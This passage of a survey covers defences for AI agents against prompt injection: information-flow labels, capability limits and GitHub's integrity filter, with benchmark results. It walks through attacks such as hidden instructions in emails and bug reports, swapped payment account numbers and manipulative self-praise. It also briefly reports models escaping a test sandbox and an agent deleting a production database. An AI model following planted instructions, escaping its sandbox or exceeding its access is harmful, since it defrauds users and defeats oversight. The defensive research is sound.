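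| `write_file`, if the attacker had asked for it instead | None, as the call does not run | Untrusted | Blocked, because the tool does not accept an untrusted context |

The confidentiality label prevents the leak, and the integrity label would prevent the attacker from changing a file. The agent can also ask a person to approve a blocked call.

The same rules also block legitimate work. The agent has `read_file` to quote source code in its replies and `write_file` to correct typos. But `read_file` labels everything it returns as private, so the agent cannot quote any file in a public comment without approval. It also needs approval to correct a typo once it has read a bug report. A developer could fix the first problem by labelling public source files as public, but someone would then have to decide which files those are.

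### What people had to write

Jif programmers had to label variables and rewrite code to fit the labels. In these agent systems, people mostly write labels and rules for the tools, and the software determines the rest. Flume was similar in that it labelled whole processes and left most of a program's code unchanged.

| System | Labels on data | Rules for tools | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers | A policy function in Python for each tool | Keeping the policies up to date |
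| FIDES, research version | Wrappers that label the fields in tool results | Three general policies, matched to tools | Instructions that teach the model to use variables |
| SPA | A minimum secrecy and maximum integrity for each tool's output | The highest secrecy and lowest integrity each tool accepts | Two lattices and a rule for what the user may see |

Writing policies for an agent with four tools takes little work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect large organisations with hundreds of interfaces to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, though they did not measure this. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain the policies. Willison is wary of asking ordinary users to do this because he finds such policies difficult himself, even after two decades of work in application security.

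A missing label is also easy to overlook. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so the agent keeps working without the protection. SELinux had the opposite default and denied anything its policy did not explicitly allow. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled data as untrusted, which would be safer but would block more calls until developers added the missing labels.

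### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging application Slack. An agent gets 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. For the attack tests, the benchmark plants an attacker's instructions in emails, files and other data that the agent reads. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

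AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues had to add them. They marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but developers of real agents do not know in advance where attackers will plant instructions.

The results below are from tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planning model. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

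| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with checks switched off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84 percent of tasks, the same agent with labels completed 42 percent, and FIDES completed 50 percent. Hiding data in variables therefore recovered less than a quarter of the lost tasks. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, mainly because o1 was better at using variables. With o1, FIDES's lead over the labelled agent was 16 percentage points instead of 8, and it completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

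CaMeL's reported results are better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no attacks of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67 percent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues found no headline figure for FIDES's overhead, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that its calls to a second model use more tokens and time.

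### How much the labels add

Later tests separate the effect of the labels from the effect of keeping outside text away from the planning model. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Girrens and Wang tested SPA, which also writes its whole plan in advance, on all four settings with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano model.

| System and model | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
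|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

In all three cases, planning before reading stopped nearly every attack by itself. The label checks stopped the few that remained, and the number of completed tasks fell by almost half. Garby and colleagues explain that planning worked on the banking tasks because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the agent's plan would never include. A plan to summarise recent transactions, for instance, has no step that sends money.

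The CaMeL results come from a competing system's developers, some attack runs did not finish, and the test covers only 16 banking tasks, each run three times. Banking is also a poor fit for labels. By Costa and colleagues' count, 44 percent of its tasks require the agent to choose its steps after reading data, compared with 5 percent of workspace tasks, so the drop in completed tasks is probably larger than it would be for office work. Still, both models completed exactly the same share of tasks with the checks on, which suggests that the rules limited completion and a better model would not have raised it much.

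AgentDojo may also understate how much labels contribute. Its standard attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions, which don't alter a fixed plan. An attacker who expects the agent to pay an invoice can leave the plan alone and change the account number, and only a label or some other check on the number will catch the change. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most results for such defences come from attacks chosen before the defence existed, so the results may not hold against attackers who study the defence first.

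The completion rates may also make labels look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that researchers compare a labelled agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent whose every action is treated as approved. Many products, however, ask the user before every consequential action. In the paper's tests, adding basic label checks reduced these requests by a factor of up to 1.5 with no fall in completed tasks. An agent that asks for approval only when a rule would block it can therefore interrupt the user less often than an ordinary one, even if it finishes fewer tasks by itself.

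### Attacks that break no rule

Some attacks succeed without an unauthorised tool call. An email can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it, since showing the user a summary is allowed. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. One submission includes a sentence claiming that leading experts consider the paper the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The sentence contains no instruction, and the agent had to read the paper to do its job.

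Qu and colleagues express the missing protection as an equation. Let J(q, d) be the agent's judgement when the user asks q about data d, and let δ be an addition that should make no difference, such as self-praise. The agent's judgement is sound if

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. Labels cannot enforce this, because they record where the text came from and not whether it deserves to change the agent's mind. CaMeL also relies on its tools to do what their descriptions promise, so a malicious tool can steal data without breaking any of its rules.

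### One document taints the rest of the run

FIDES's context rule causes label creep. Microsoft acknowledges that once the agent has read an untrusted bug report, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the context.

The user's own request often makes this unavoidable. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file taints the context, and FIDES then blocks the payment. In other cases, the model taints the context unnecessarily. In one Slack task, it did so by listing all the channels even though the user had named the one to use.

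Retrying after a mistake can have the same effect. If an agent's first program reads a web page and then fails, the error message may contain text from that page. A second program written in response to the error is therefore untrusted. Garby and colleagues avoid this in their agent, Randori, which first tests its programs on simulated data that no attacker can reach. Only a program that works on the simulated data runs on the real data.

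Memory extends the problem beyond a single request. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from Acme and remember the details. An attacker has changed the account number. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent saved the details without their label, the false number would now appear to come from its own trustworthy notes.

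SPA stores each result with its security label and a description of what the result is for. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description, which is enough for it to write a plan that retrieves the invoice and pays it. Before running anything, SPA follows the labels through the plan, finds that an untrusted account number would reach the payment tool, and rejects the plan. It also checks both branches of any condition, which avoids the leak that Fenton described.

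To test this, Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored something a later one needed, SPA retrieved it about 90 percent of the time, so hiding the contents from the planning model did little to prevent reuse. But label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. All the requests in a test belonged to one session, so the experiment did not cover memory that builds up over weeks. Since SPA has no way to endorse data, an item that enters memory as untrusted stays untrusted.

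SPA is less useful partly because it abandons a whole request if a tool call would break a rule. It does this because the model could otherwise keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed the checks. About 53 percent of SPA's single-request runs ended this way. FIDES instead tells the planning model which call it blocked, so the model can try another approach. If showing the user a particular item would break a rule, SPA hides only that item and shows the rest.

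### Loosening the labels

One remedy is to label smaller pieces of data. FIDES can hide the body of an email and still show the planning model its date. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate integrity requirements for each argument of a tool, so that the account number on a payment must be trusted but the message to the recipient need not be. Finer labels require more decisions, and any of them can be wrong. In one banking task, FIDES let the agent change the user's password after the agent noticed a suspiciously large transaction. Transaction amounts counted as trusted because none of the benchmark's attacks used them, but anyone who sends the user money can choose the amount.

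Finer labels also stop helping once a model has read the data, because the model processes everything in its context together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that, for now, researchers can only assume that a model's output depends on all of its input. Costa and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which software identifies the earlier messages that affected an answer and asks the model to answer again using only those. The new answer needs only those messages' labels, but the agent has to do extra work.

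*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing fixed labels with soft ones, which would estimate how much of an output's information comes from each source. An agent could then still base a payment on an answer that contained almost no information from a web page. This would reduce label creep, but it would replace a guarantee with an estimate, and someone would have to decide how much influence is too much. A small amount of information can also matter a great deal, as when an account number on an invoice determines who gets the money.

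The paper suggests two ways to measure influence. Software could remove or alter an input and check whether the agent's actions change, but this would take many extra runs and reveal little about alterations nobody tried. Alternatively, researchers could work out enough of the model's internal reasoning to build a simpler substitute and track labels through that. Any difference between the substitute and the real model would be a gap in the protection.

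Another approach is to help the agent avoid taint. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model information about the labels and rules and requires it to justify opening a variable. Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help. The same checks still apply when the model plans badly, so these changes do not weaken security.

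Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data. If a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, the user can approve the email once instead of approving all ten calls. Endorsement and the better planning together reduced requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9. But if the user endorses an email without noticing a hostile line in it, the integrity rule will no longer stop the agent from following that line. Prudentia has no equivalent for declassification, because whether it is safe to release private data depends heavily on who will receive it.

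Digital signatures could help people decide what to endorse, for example by proving that instructions for a piece of software came from its maker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature proves where a document came from but not that the document is safe.

Randori lets the planning model write endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data. With Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus model, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with endorsement and 62.5 percent without it. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues report that without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but cannot pay the genuine bill either.

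## 2025–2026: Limiting which tools an AI agent can call

Information-flow labels block some uses of a dangerous tool but leave the agent with access to it. A simpler precaution is to withhold the tool. An agent that summarises email cannot send money if nobody has connected it to the bank, even if it tries to follow an instruction hidden in a message. Saltzer and Schroeder called this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority it needs to do its job.

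Many agents have access to far more than they need. Alhindi cites an attack on an agent connected to GitHub. A public bug report contained an instruction to copy data from private repositories into a public one, and the agent was able to comply because its access token worked for every repository. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

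### One protection domain per agent and tool

Limits on which tools an agent can call usually depend on a filter or container running on an ordinary operating system, and a flaw in the filter, container or operating system can defeat the limit. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through the package proxy, their only way out. Alhindi therefore moved the limits into seL4, the formally verified microkernel.

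Each agent and tool runs in its own protection domain, which has its own memory and capabilities. The language model runs outside the system. To call a tool, the agent needs a capability for a channel to it. The kernel checks the capability and gives the tool a number, called a badge, that identifies the caller. The agent cannot change its badge, so a bank tool can record which agent approved a payment without relying on the agent to identify itself.

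A tool can also have a separate channel for each function, so that one agent can approve payments and another can make them. This applies Clark and Wilson's separation of duty to software. Two agents hand work to each other through shared memory that only they can reach.

To build such a system, a developer writes a short policy file listing the tools each agent may call and the agents it may hand work to. A generator turns the file into a full system description, and seL4's own tools build a bootable image from that description. For a team of five agents and five tools, the image had 22 protection domains and 43 channels, and the generated list of capabilities and other objects was 60,207 lines long. People had to write SELinux's example policy, which was about as long, themselves.

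The prototype does not inherit all of seL4's guarantees. It ran on an emulated computer in a configuration that the proofs do not cover, and nobody has finished verifying the software that hands out the capabilities at startup.

### Attacks that need only the permitted tools

Alhindi tested the design on the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agent held capabilities for every function in one setup and only for the functions the task needed in the other. The model received descriptions of all the functions in both setups, so only the capabilities differed.

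| Result | All functions | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Successful attacks when planted text had to deceive the model | 48% | 7% |
| Successful attacks when a script controlled the agent | 248 of 249 | 67 of those 248 |

The deceived model tried 2,095 calls to functions for which it held no capability, and the kernel refused them all. Every attack that still succeeded therefore used only functions the task needed. About half used `send_money`. An agent that has to pay a bill must hold a capability for that function, and the capability does not restrict who receives the money.

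The fall in completed tasks from 68 to 58 percent was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real drop. Some tasks failed because the model chose an unnecessary function and the kernel blocked it.

The script's result is more durable than GPT-4o-mini's because it doesn't depend on what a model decides. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist AgentDojo's standard attacks much better, so the 48 percent would be lower today. The script made every call the attacker wanted, and the kernel still stopped 73 percent of the attacks, including 97 in banking. Garby and colleagues had counted the same number of banking cases in which the attacker needed a tool outside CaMeL's plan, so the benchmark's mix of attacks probably accounts for much of the protection in both systems.

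Both results also reflect a best case for choosing permissions. Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's reference solution, which lists the functions a correct answer uses. Someone setting up a real agent has no such solution and would probably grant more permissions.

### A safe set of agents that makes an unsafe team

Even well-chosen permissions can combine badly. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's mailbox and sends replies. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

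- It reads untrusted input (U).
- It can reach private data (P).
- It can change something or send information out (C).

The email assistant has all three, so an attacker who sends it a message may be able to make it leak the mailbox.

Alhindi applied the rule to a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The email agent reads invoices and passes them to the invoice agent, which compares them with the firm's orders. A coordinator divides the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. All the agents except the email agent can write to a shared ledger.

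| Agent | What it can do | Properties | Can email text reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the inbox | U | Yes, directly |
| Invoice | Read the firm's records, write to the ledger | P, C | Yes, from the email agent |
| Coordinator | See the bank's status, add payees, stop agents, write to the ledger | P, C | Yes, from the invoice agent |
| Approval | Read the firm's records, approve payments, write to the ledger | P, C | Yes, through the ledger |
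| Payment | See the bank's status, make payments, write to the ledger | P, C | Yes, through the ledger |

No agent has all three properties, so each one keeps the rule. But text moves between them. Alhindi's check draws an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can write to memory that y reads, or to a tool that y reads. Let R(U) be the agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, R(P) those that private data can reach, and F(a) the functions agent a can call. The team breaks the rule if

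there is an agent a in R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes a function labelled C.

Four of the five agents meet this condition. The check can run before the system starts because the kernel enforces the description that the arrows come from, so no agent can open another path later.

To test the prediction, Alhindi put a malicious email in the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice, a new bank account number and a request for any AI assistant to update the supplier's account. In 23 of 40 runs the request reached the coordinator, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. The attacker received no money, because the agents had approved each invoice with the old account before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

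The fix replaced the email agent with an extractor, a small program that contains no model. It returns only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, or reports that the email is not an invoice. In 40 runs with the extractor, the note reached no agent and no account changed.

The extractor does the job of Clark and Wilson's rule C5 on raw input, so it again needs certification. The check assumes that the extracted fields carry no instructions, so someone has to ensure, for example, that the supplier field cannot hold a paragraph of free text. A parser doesn't help if the team has to understand a customer's complaint. The author then has to cut links between agents or take away private data or powers.

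### Progent's rules on arguments

Limiting the recipient of a payment requires a rule about the call's arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that checks each call against rules such as these, in simplified form:

```
allow read_emails    when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg when to = "alice"
```

Progent blocks any tool call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools needed to do this. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes letting the agent send messages only to that name.

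An automatic solver compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change without asking when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Anything else is an expansion and needs approval. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the model follows it, the new permission for `send_email` is an expansion that the user can refuse.

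In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little change in the number of tasks completed. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the approval step did not contribute to these reductions. The initial policy alone lowered the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a careful reviewer checked the policies, no attacks succeeded. Filtering whole tools did worse on both security and completed tasks, because it must either block a tool or allow every use of it.

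*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), commenting on an earlier version, objects that the updates still depend on a model to recognise malicious text in tool results. The solver partly addresses this, because a deceived model can no longer add permissions unnoticed. But a narrower policy can still be wrong. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill without naming the payee, the first policy may have to allow payments to anyone. An attacker who has altered the bill could get the model to limit payments to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept the change because it narrows the policy.

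### Checking the code an agent writes

Some agents write short programs that combine several tools. A compiler can then check a whole program before any of it runs, as Jif's did. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe TACIT, which makes an agent write in a restricted form of the language Scala. The agent can reach files, networks and other programs only through capabilities, and the type of each function records which capabilities it uses. In simplified form:

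```
secret.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))  // rejected
```

Here `secret` wraps confidential text, and `map` applies a function to that text but accepts only functions that use no capabilities. The second function uses `file`, so the compiler rejects the program. Ordinary capabilities cannot stop a program that holds both a secret and a network connection from leaking the secret, but TACIT can, because code that sees the secret cannot use the connection.

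The types also help revoke access. A program receives access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would keep that access after the block ends.

TACIT treats the model that runs the agent as untrusted and keeps secrets in a wrapper. If the agent prints a secret, the user sees the text, but the model receives only "Classified(****)". A separate, trusted model can summarise secrets, but its summaries are wrapped too. Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, including 11 in which the user directly asked for secrets. No secrets leaked with the wrapper in place. Without it, MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in 8 of those 11 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.

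Writing Scala did not reduce the agents' performance much. They did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls on a customer-service benchmark, and slightly worse on a software-repair benchmark. On AgentDojo, only one attack counted as successful; the agent had booked the right hotel but quoted a review recommending another. Odersky and colleagues say the agents completed a share of AgentDojo tasks comparable to CaMeL's, but one of the two models, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, did much worse on the workspace tasks, completing 53 percent with TACIT and 81 percent with CaMeL.

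*Language-Based Agent Control* applies the same idea in Haskell, in a system called ELBA. The developer gives the agent a list of functions and the type that its program must have. For an agent that compiles bibliographies, the function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can obtain only by fetching entries from the DBLP database. The agent can sort and filter entries freely, but a program that writes an invented one fails the type check. In a test on 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a false author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent. Types can therefore prevent some of a model's mistakes as well as attacks.

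For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA used an existing Haskell library that tracks labels under a low-water-mark rule. With the rule on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 for CaMeL, but took about three times as long. The newer models resisted all the standard attacks even with no rules in force, so the researchers modified ELBA to make its sub-agents obey any planted instruction. Up to 42 percent of attacks then succeeded without the rule, and none succeeded with it. Label creep remained a problem even with the labels in a type-checked language, as the rule cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

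### What people have to declare

| System | Declared by a person | Left to software |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on seL4 | Each agent's tools and links, and which functions are U, P or C | Creating the capabilities and checking the team |
| Progent | Any permanent rules, and who approves expansions | Writing and updating the rules for each task |
| TACIT | A typed version of each tool, the confidential folders and the access for each job | Writing programs that pass the compiler |
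| ELBA | The permitted functions, the type of the result and any labels on data | Writing programs that pass the compiler |

In the last two rows, a model satisfies the compiler, a job that Jif left to the programmer, and it seldom needs many attempts. On the customer-service benchmark, Odersky and colleagues found that at most 8 percent of programs needed a retry, and those usually needed only one or two. ELBA gave up in 7 of 2,688 runs. The agents could mostly turn compiler warnings into working code, which the programmers in the CHERI study often could not do.

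People still have to design the interfaces. TACIT's shared library has about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more, about as many as the ordinary tool descriptions they replaced. Whoever writes the interfaces has to understand a feature that is still experimental and must be switched on, according to *What's in the Box* (2025). A mistake in an interface affects every program the agent writes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms dealt with errors in the policy itself.

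### Old software

The seL4 design has the same trouble with existing software as the capability computers did. Most agent frameworks cannot run in its protection domains, so Alhindi wrote the agent loop in a small version of Python and the tools in C. Running a framework inside a Linux virtual machine would avoid the rewriting but weaken the guarantees. ELBA requires the whole application to be written in Haskell.

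TACIT and Progent avoid most of this by working at the point where agents call tools. TACIT connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking agents to tools and data, so existing agents can use it without modification. Progent can run as a proxy, which a user sets up by changing a few addresses. But the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent unless a developer adds a few lines to the agent's code. TACIT has a similar gap because its types do not control what an outside program does once the agent has started it.

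### Permissions nobody knows in advance

SELinux's developers could watch a web server and list the files it used. The tools an agent needs depend on each request, and sometimes on a document it has not yet read, as with Alice's email. The agent's developer can grant every tool that might be useful, which gives an attacker more tools to misuse, or let the agent ask for more as it works.

Requests were rare in Progent's tests, where only 6 percent of policy updates expanded permissions. Permissions also need to end on time. Rashidi describes PORTICO, which withdraws each permission when its subtask is finished, and AgentBound, which analyzes an MCP server's source code to work out which permissions the server needs. This analysis can identify what a tool can do, but not whether the current task requires it.

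### Agents created at run time

Alhindi's team check requires every agent and link to be fixed before the system starts. That suits an accounts office but not an agent that creates helpers or installs new skills while running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that online marketplaces offer over a million skills for one popular family of agents. A skill is mostly a written description of how to do something, and the model decides which tools to call as it follows the description, so nobody can get a reliable list of permissions from the skill itself.

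Under Dennis and Van Horn's capability model, a program could pass on only rights it held, so the model already covered new programs. ELBA applies the same principle using types. A sub-agent's program must fit the type its parent's code expects, so the parent can tighten the limits it passes on but cannot loosen them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) extends the principle to agents that write their own tools and restart from saved copies. A new tool changes which requests the agent can make but gives it no new permissions, and restoring an old copy does not bring back permissions revoked since it was saved. In tests on 33 tasks, Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals.

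Reducing each agent's authority would not have protected the accounts team, because its agents already had little authority and the danger came from the text they exchanged. Agent libOS therefore also keeps labels on messages between agents and checks that the recipient is allowed to receive them. A system whose agents change while it runs needs these labels because nobody can map the message flows between them in advance.

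## 2026: Which of these controls agent products have shipped

Most of the agent systems described so far are research prototypes. To find out which controls companies had put into products, three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) studied 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Their paper, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, compares these products with 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins.

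The researchers worked from official documentation, engineering blogs, public incident reports and system cards (developers' published accounts of how a system behaves). They counted a control only if a person takes part in it, even just by stating the task. Two researchers separately classified a random fifth of the papers and products, then resolved their disagreements. One then classified the rest, and the other made spot checks.

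| Control | What a person does | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses an action before the agent takes it | 5 | 15 |
| Written policy | Writes rules for the agent to follow | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks data or tools as more or less trusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Makes a request, which software then compares with the agent's actions | 5 | 0 |

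The figure for written policies is probably too high. The researchers' list has 14 entries, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so it covers only 11 products. Companies may also choose not to describe some controls in public documents. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between the first three rows and the last two.

Scope limits are the most like the older models of the popular controls, and some products enforce them with the same operating-system features. On a Mac, Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run commands inside Seatbelt, the sandbox that Watson and colleagues compared with Capsicum. Codex starts with no network access. Aider has no sandbox. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database. The UCLA researchers trace this to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task.

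### Why no product had trust labels

The UCLA researchers argue that the work of labelling does not fully explain the count of zero. If it did, the easier forms of labelling should have appeared in products first. One research design, PermissiveIFC, requires people to label only the data that enters the system and the places where it leaves, and infers the remaining labels. CaMeL applies a restrictive default to anything without a label. No product had adopted either approach, or intent anchoring, which requires no extra work.

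They suggest instead that labels don't match how people think. Users readily judge whether an action is risky, but they aren't used to thinking of a data source or tool as trusted or untrusted. The researchers had not yet tested this idea on users.

The evidence from PermissiveIFC and CaMeL that effort didn't hold back adoption is weaker than it looks. CaMeL still requires someone to write a policy for each tool. Labels stop agents from completing some legitimate tasks, even when the labels take little work to write. Companies also had little time to adopt either system, because PermissiveIFC dates from 2024 and CaMeL from 2025.

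The count of zero also depends on a narrow definition. Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer, which protects the company's business agents, labels data internally, but the researchers excluded it because users cannot see the labels. Windows Vista and Android might have scored zero by the same test, because both largely hid their labels. In the past, the labels that reached the most devices were ones users could ignore, so a count that excludes hidden labels could miss the kind most likely to spread.

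### GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub has since shipped labels that people can see and change. Its Agentic Workflows run coding agents on a repository to sort bug reports, write tests or update documentation. Maintainers describe the job in plain English, and the software turns the description into an automated task. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), GitHub took the product out of preview on October 28, 2026 and offered it on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans.

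GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, describes a design that assumes the agent will misbehave. The agent runs in its own container, without access to passwords or keys. It can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. After it stops, other software checks the proposals against limits the maintainers set, such as a maximum of three pull requests (proposed changes to the code). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that these protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant direct write permission or add custom jobs.

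In March, GitHub also promised controls based on who had written each piece of content. By May, GitHub's documentation described them under the name integrity filtering. The filter gives every bug report, comment and code change one of five levels. In a public repository, they work roughly as follows, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes accepted into the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
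| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and from trusted bots |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The author of a workflow sets a minimum level, m. If i(o) is the level of an item o, the agent can read o only if

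m ≤ i(o).

This is Biba's rule against reading down, with the minimum, m, in place of the program's own level. Suppose a project has an accepted code change, a maintainer's bug report, a regular contributor's comment and a stranger's bug report. With the minimum set to "approved", the agent receives only the first two. The filter removes the others before the text reaches the model, and records what it removed so that maintainers can adjust the setting.

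Because m stays fixed while the agent runs, the agent avoids the label creep that affects FIDES. But, as with Biba's strict policy, the agent cannot read much of what people write to the project.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains that the filter has two parts. A guard looks up facts about each item, such as its author's role, and tags the item accordingly. A reference monitor then compares sets of tags without interpreting them. To cover another data source, such as the project tracker Jira, GitHub would have to write a new guard but could leave the monitor unchanged. This keeps the monitor small, as James Anderson wanted in 1972, but the guard must still be trusted because a wrong tag would let hostile text through.

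### Labels from existing records

Maintainers don't have to label anything first, because GitHub already records who belongs to a project and which changes its maintainers have accepted. UMIP used Linux file permissions in the same way. But these records were made for other purposes, so they don't always show whether content can be trusted. A maintainer who accepts a code change has usually checked whether the code works, not whether a comment in it contains instructions for an agent. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker posts from it counts as approved.

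Maintainers can also endorse individual items. Suppose a stranger reports a bug, so the report starts at none. If the workflow lists "human-reviewed" as an approval label and a maintainer adds that label to the report, its level becomes

max(none, approved) = approved,

and the agent can read it. A refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", returns the report to none and overrides the approval. No label can raise the level of content from a blocked user.

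An optional feature does the same with emoji reactions. A thumbs-up or a heart from a qualified maintainer raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to none. Clark and Wilson wanted someone to certify the program that upgrades data, whereas here a person upgrades each item with a click. Clicking is much less work than certifying a program, but a maintainer may give a bug report a thumbs-up because it is helpful, without checking it for hidden instructions.

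In public repositories, the filter requires content to be rated at least "approved" unless the workflow's author chooses a different minimum. Private repositories have no default minimum, and everything in them counts as approved anyway. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a bug report in a private repository, the filter therefore treats the email as trusted.

The public default also interferes with sorting bug reports from the public, one of the product's main uses. The agent has to read what strangers write, so the workflow's author must lower the minimum. GitHub suggests lowering it to `unapproved`, which still hides reports from people with no history on the project. For spam detection, GitHub suggests `none` and warns that someone should review the agent's output before applying it.

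Integrity filtering is on by default in public repositories, and it enforces its rule rather than relying on the model to comply. It also meets the UCLA researchers' test, because maintainers can see and set the labels. The researchers' count of zero may have been accurate for the 21 products they examined in April, but by October it was no longer true of all agent products.

### GitLost

The integrity filter is based on decentralized information-flow control, the approach that Flume and HiStar used, but it enforces that model's integrity rules and not the matching rules for secrecy. GitHub's software records when an agent has read data from a private repository but does not stop the agent from publishing that data. GitHub Next acknowledges that integrity filtering therefore cannot prevent leaks from one repository to another.

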